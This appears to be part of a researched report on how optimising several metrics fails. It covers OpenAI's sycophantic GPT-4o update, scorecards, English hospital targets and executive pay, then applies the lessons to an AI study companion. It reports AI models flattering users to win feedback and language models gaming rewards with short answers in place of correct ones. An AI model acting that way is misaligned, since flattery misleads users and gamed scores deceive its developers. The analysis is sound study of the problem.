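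OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its forum. A longer horizon alone might not have helped, since flattery remained appealing throughout the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. A direct test for flattery could have caught the problem before launch.

OpenAI promised to add such a test. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good and the concern rests on testers' judgement. This minimum standard doesn't depend entirely on a number, so a model can't meet it just by pleasing the people in the trial.

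The explanation is consistent with the controlled experiments in which an easy reward outweighed a better one, but OpenAI did not report testing it by retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. It also did not publish the weights or the test scores.

### Return visits as a long-term metric

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025), published in August 2025, that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also said it paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

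This is one metric measured over nested periods, so the extra periods don't remove the weaknesses of retention. A student who had learned to work alone might stop visiting and count as a loss. OpenAI acknowledges that less time in the product often means it worked, and the same could be true of fewer visits. Regular users are also more likely to keep paying, as OpenAI says it hopes they will, so the company has a reason to favour this metric whether or not it tracks wellbeing.

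In the statement, OpenAI also said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure real-world usefulness over the long term, though it didn't say how. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. More than 90 physicians had helped write scoring guides for whole conversations, which could reveal problems that a rating of one reply would miss.

Public data on ChatGPT also cover use more than its effects. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people use the product more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. A useful tool and growing dependence would both produce this pattern.

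### What company records leave out

Outsiders may never hear of a bad update that a second metric stopped before release, but failures can become public. The Facebook documents came from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Gizmodo, which published some of them, calls the material "unfiltered, if fragmented". OpenAI had to explain a fault that it had already released to the public.

We can learn little about how often layered metrics work by counting public cases, because successes and failures may not become public at the same rate. Suppose 100 companies add a metric, and 80 products improve while 20 get worse. If one in twenty of the successes and half of the failures become public, outsiders hear of four successes and ten failures, and might wrongly conclude that extra metrics usually backfire. The bias can also go the other way, because companies choose which successes to describe. The accounts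 of Google's adverts and YouTube's ranking, for example, come from people who built those systems. A single well-documented case can still show that a particular failure happens outside the laboratory.

The larger gap is that companies rarely measure the true objective. Most of the later outcomes they measured in these cases were clicks, visits or activity. When companies did ask about wellbeing, they usually found no change. For instance, when Instagram tested hiding like counts on posts, people reported 2% less negative comparison with others, but their general wellbeing stayed the same.

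Cunningham and colleagues conclude that changes to ranking typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A company needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Facebook can easily run a test that large, but most start-ups can't.

Staff at one platform said that "a narrow scope works". They could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it much harder to raise general wellbeing. A company applying this to a study companion would track specific harms, such as students losing sleep or becoming unable to work without help, and would survey life satisfaction only when it had enough students to detect a change.

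## Organisations that judge people by several metrics

Employers and governments judged people by several metrics long before companies judged software that way. In 1991 two economists explained why strong rewards for easily measured work can do harm, and later studies of shops, hospitals and chief executives found many of the problems the economists had described. Some targets also brought real improvements.

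### Why weak rewards can be best

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for test scores may make teachers work harder, but it also affects which parts of the job they focus on.

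Suppose a teacher is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and divides her time however the school prefers. The school values basic skills and thinking skills equally, and the benefit from each is the square root of the hours spent on it. She therefore spends 20 hours on each, for a total benefit of √20 + √20 ≈ 8.9. If the school then adds a bonus for test scores, every hour spent on thinking skills reduces her bonus, so she spends all her time on basic skills. Even if the bonus persuades her to work 50 hours, the benefit falls to √50 ≈ 7.1. She would have to work more than 80 hours for the school to do better than with the fixed salary.

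Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when one task isn't measured and the rest of the work is worthless without it, a fixed wage is better than any bonus proportional to the measured task, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

Most teachers do care how they spend their time, so a small bonus wouldn't shift all of it. A more general version of the model allows for this. If the test is perfectly reliable, the best bonus is

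bonus per unit of tested work = value of that unit − k × value of a unit of untested work

where k is the amount of untested work that the teacher drops for each extra unit of tested work. If both kinds are worth £10 a unit and k is 0.5, the bonus should be £5. If k is 1, there should be no bonus. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking skills, k is negative and the bonus should exceed £10. Noise in the test makes the best bonus smaller, because the teacher's pay then depends partly on luck.

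The conclusion resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that an AI system will use up attributes its objective omits. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies don't require better metrics. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak incentives. The employer can also forbid activities that compete for a worker's time, which may be why jobs with hard-to-measure results often have many rules.

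Some business practices fit the model. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where it was hard to measure what each person sold. But Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two explanations for that pattern, and it doesn't support one over the other.

### The balanced scorecard

In 1992, Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed that organisations use more measures. Their balanced scorecard usually has 15 to 20, covering finance, customers, internal processes, and innovation and learning. Some record the results of past decisions, and others are meant to predict future results. According to Griffith and Neely (2008), in *Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams*, the design addresses two problems: staff who chase one target and neglect everything else, and bosses who base rewards on personal impressions.

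The scorecard therefore resembles the layered objective, though it came earlier. It also has a similar problem with time, because financial results arrive later than most of the other measures. Bartlett warns in a dissertation that evaluators who don't know how long results take may blame managers for outcomes they have not yet had time to affect.

Griffith and Neely studied a distributor of heating and plumbing products that tried a scorecard in one British division from August 2002 to July 2004. Staff had previously received a bonus based on their branch's profits. Under the new scheme, the company graded each branch every month on 17 measures. A green grade was worth 3 points, an amber one 1.5 and a red one nothing. Each point added £1 to the bonus of an ordinary employee, who could therefore earn at most £51 a month, or about 5% of salary. The total cost of bonuses stayed about the same.

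The researchers compared each scorecard branch with the nearest branch of another division, which kept the old bonus. Over the two years, sales in the scorecard branches rose by £4,538 a month relative to the others. But labour and transport costs rose too, so profits didn't improve, and later they fell.

Branches that did well on the non-financial measures increased their profits, whether or not they had been profitable before. This suggests that the company had chosen sensible measures, although capable managers might simply have improved everything at once. Branches with experienced managers also gained more. In interviews, managers complained about unreliable data and about measures they couldn't control. One said he worked on the measures he could "influence easily". The scheme encouraged this, because moving a measure from amber to green earned each employee £1.50, regardless of the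 effect on the business.

The trial can't show whether the number of measures caused these effects, because the company also took away managers' discretion over bonuses and gave them much more information.

*Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms* (Ittner, Larcker and Randall, 2003) found that firms using scorecards were more satisfied with their measurement systems but performed almost no better economically. Albertsen and Lueg's 2014 review concluded that the scorecard's relevance was still unproven.

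### Many objectives or none

The economist Michael Jensen argued that a manager with many objectives has none. If a scorecard doesn't state how to weigh customer satisfaction against costs, a manager can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever measure improved. Griffith and Neely report that Jensen accepted scorecards as a source of information but expected them to fail as an incentive.

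His objection is really to the lack of a rule for combining the measures. A weighted sum of 17 measures is a single objective, and so is scoring by the worst measure. The distributor had a rule, but equal points didn't reflect what each measure was worth to the business.

Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer (2003) studied a large retail bank's scorecard bonus plan, which let supervisors weigh the measures as they saw fit. According to a summary by Martin, an emeritus accounting professor, supervisors gave financial measures more weight than non-financial ones. They didn't favour the non-financial measures that best predicted financial results. They also ignored some measures, added considerations that weren't on the scorecard and changed their criteria from one period to the next. Staff complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

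The supervisors' behaviour was probably not unusual. Rich (2007), in *Interpreting the balanced scorecard*, found that managers apply their own weights if nobody provides any, and are unlikely to use all the measures. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on a Citibank scorecard, judging performance ultimately requires a single score, so an evaluator without an explicit rule for combining measures will use an implicit one. If the study-companion company published its three indices without such a rule, whoever decided on the next release would still weight them, perhaps without noticing.

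### English health targets

From 2001, the English health service published a yearly star rating for each hospital trust, and later for ambulance and other trusts. Each rating summarised about 50 kinds of target, a few of which were "key". Managers whose trusts did poorly were publicly embarrassed and could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected evidence of what followed. The table covers three of the main targets.

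| Target | Reported improvement | Gaming that investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Patients spend no more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) | Share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Patients waited in ambulances outside; hospitals cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while the count was on |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000; the worst managed nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes |
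| Limits on waits for planned hospital admission | Waits of over a year had almost disappeared by March 2003 | Deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 trusts checked |

Some of the improvement was almost certainly real. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services without star ratings, and in March 2003 between 10% and 22% of patients on their waiting lists had waited over a year. LSE, Bevan's university, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who later judged that English waiting times fell "sharply and steadily".

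But the official figures probably exaggerated the gains. In those figures, the share of patients who left A&E within four hours rose from 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004–05. In independent surveys, the share who said they had left within four hours rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but by their account the improvement was less than half as large. The surveys were a useful check because hospital staff didn't control them.

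The most serious harm occurred in work that no target covered. One large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The ratings were based on some 50 kinds of target but were still unrelated to the clinical quality of adult critical care. A trust could have three stars, the top rating, and still contain a dangerously poor service.

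Bevan and Hood blame weak auditing for much of the uncertainty. When a hospital reports that it has met a target, ministers can't tell whether care has improved, unmeasured care has got worse or someone has altered the data. Nobody checked systematically, and Bevan and Hood suspect that the government preferred not to look. They recommend independent audits of the data, more face-to-face inspection, and some unpredictability in what inspectors measure and when. They also propose keeping targets, because the alternatives have well-known problems.

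### When executives can sell their shares

Companies often try to make chief executives think ahead by paying them in shares or options that vest later, which means the executive gets full rights to them only after a set period. The metric is the share price, and the vesting date largely determines its horizon. The share price is a surrogate that an executive can raise for a while at the company's expense, for example by cutting research. Investors may take years to notice the damage, although in principle the price reflects their forecasts of all future profits and so should discourage short-sighted decisions.

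In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) examined what companies do in quarters when more of their chief executive's shares and options vest. Boards had granted this equity several years earlier, so the timing of vesting is unlikely to reflect current investment opportunities. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, annual growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is $2 million, or 11% of average investment. Companies also issued more optimistic earnings guidance in the same quarter. According to the finance magazine *CFO*, the average chief executive sold $140,000 more in shares.

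Cutting investment isn't always a mistake, since some projects waste money. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, explains that the original study couldn't use long-run share prices to determine whether the cuts were short-sighted, because many other decisions affect those prices. The follow-up examined share buybacks and acquisitions. Companies did more of both when their chief executive's equity was vesting, and their shares performed worse over the following years. This makes it more likely that the investment cuts were short-sighted, although it isn't direct evidence about them.

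Other evidence comes from companies that stopped deferring pay. An American accounting rule adopted in 2004 made firms count stock options as an expense, and 723 firms responded by removing the vesting periods on their chief executives' options. *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* finds that chief executives with shorter-term incentives then spent less on long-term investment. The firms chose to do this, so they may have differed from those that didn't. But they had an accounting reason that had little to do with their investment plans.

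Longer deferral therefore seems to discourage some short-sighted cuts. It also moves the date on which a temporary boost is rewarded, but the executive still knows that date. Spreading the measurements out or choosing their dates at random would make such a boost less rewarding, as it would with the study companion's easy last fortnight.

### Human judgement beside the metrics

A supervisor may know that an employee raised sales by misleading customers, even if no metric shows it. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy (1994) analysed how firms can use such knowledge by combining formal metrics with discretionary bonuses. Kuang (2018) cites their work to support the view that subjective evaluation can be more accurate, because it draws on relevant information that a contract can't specify. But Kuang notes that favouritism and evaluators' limited ability to weigh information can cancel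 out this benefit, as they seem to have done at the bank.

Discretionary bonuses also depend on trust, because an employee can't easily prove in court that she deserved one. In Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model, the employer keeps its promise only if the future relationship is worth more than the bonus. Suppose an employer owes £10,000, and breaking the promise would cost it £2,000 a year in lost cooperation. At a discount rate of 10%, the present value of that loss is £2,000 / 0.1 = £20,000, so the employer pays. If better formal metrics cut the yearly loss to £800, its present value would be £8,000 and the employer would break the promise. Improving the metrics can therefore undermine the judgement-based bonuses that were making up for the metrics' flaws.

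Supervisors can also start from a metric and adjust the score. In *Subjective Adjustments to Objective Performance Measures*, Woods (2008) examined 434 measures of 111 audit managers whose supervisors could raise or lower each score. Woods found that these adjustments had both benefits and drawbacks.

The bank's supervisors had much wider discretion, since they could ignore a measure altogether. A narrower power, such as withholding credit but not awarding it, would leave reviewers less room for favouritism and still let them act on a problem that the metrics missed. OpenAI has promised to use this kind of power by letting testers' concerns block a release even when the numbers look good.

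### How far the lessons apply to AI

Fifty kinds of health target missed the quality of critical care, so three indices for an AI study companion will certainly miss something too. Effort also moves towards whatever is easiest to improve. The branch manager worked on the measures he could easily influence, much as the language models learnt to write short answers instead of correct ones.

However, the reason for the diversion is different. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher neglects thinking skills because she has limited time and attention. A chatbot doesn't get tired and can help thousands of students at once, so rewarding one index need not take time away from another. The indices conflict when no single reply can serve both, as when a student wants the answer but would learn more from a hint. They also compete for the student's time, which is as limited as the teacher's. Giving separate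 tasks to separate systems would be easier than splitting a person's job, but a drilling program with strong incentives could still take students' time away from a discussion program.

Weak incentives also work better with people than with chatbots because people bring their own standards. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches, and some organisations report their own failures. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, suspended heart and lung transplants after a run of bad results, before the government could intervene. A chatbot has comparable standards only if earlier training produced them. The nearest equivalent to paying a fixed salary is probably to start with a model that already behaves well and optimise it only lightly.

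Reputation also restrains people. An employee who falsifies records may lose colleagues' trust and future jobs, and an employer that breaks its promises may lose staff. An AI model has no career to protect, although the company that sells it has a reputation to protect.

The largest difference between employees and AI training may be how many options each can try. Someone at an ambulance trust had to think of altering the response times, which produced a suspicious spike just below eight minutes. Training can try millions of variations and reinforce whatever scores well, without anyone having to think of the trick. The same metrics would therefore probably fail faster with a strongly optimised AI system than with employees.

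AI developers have an advantage over hospital inspectors because they can run the same model on thousands of cases, change one detail at a time and keep the tests out of its training. Bevan and Hood wanted inspections that managers couldn't predict, and these are much easier to arrange for software than for a hospital.
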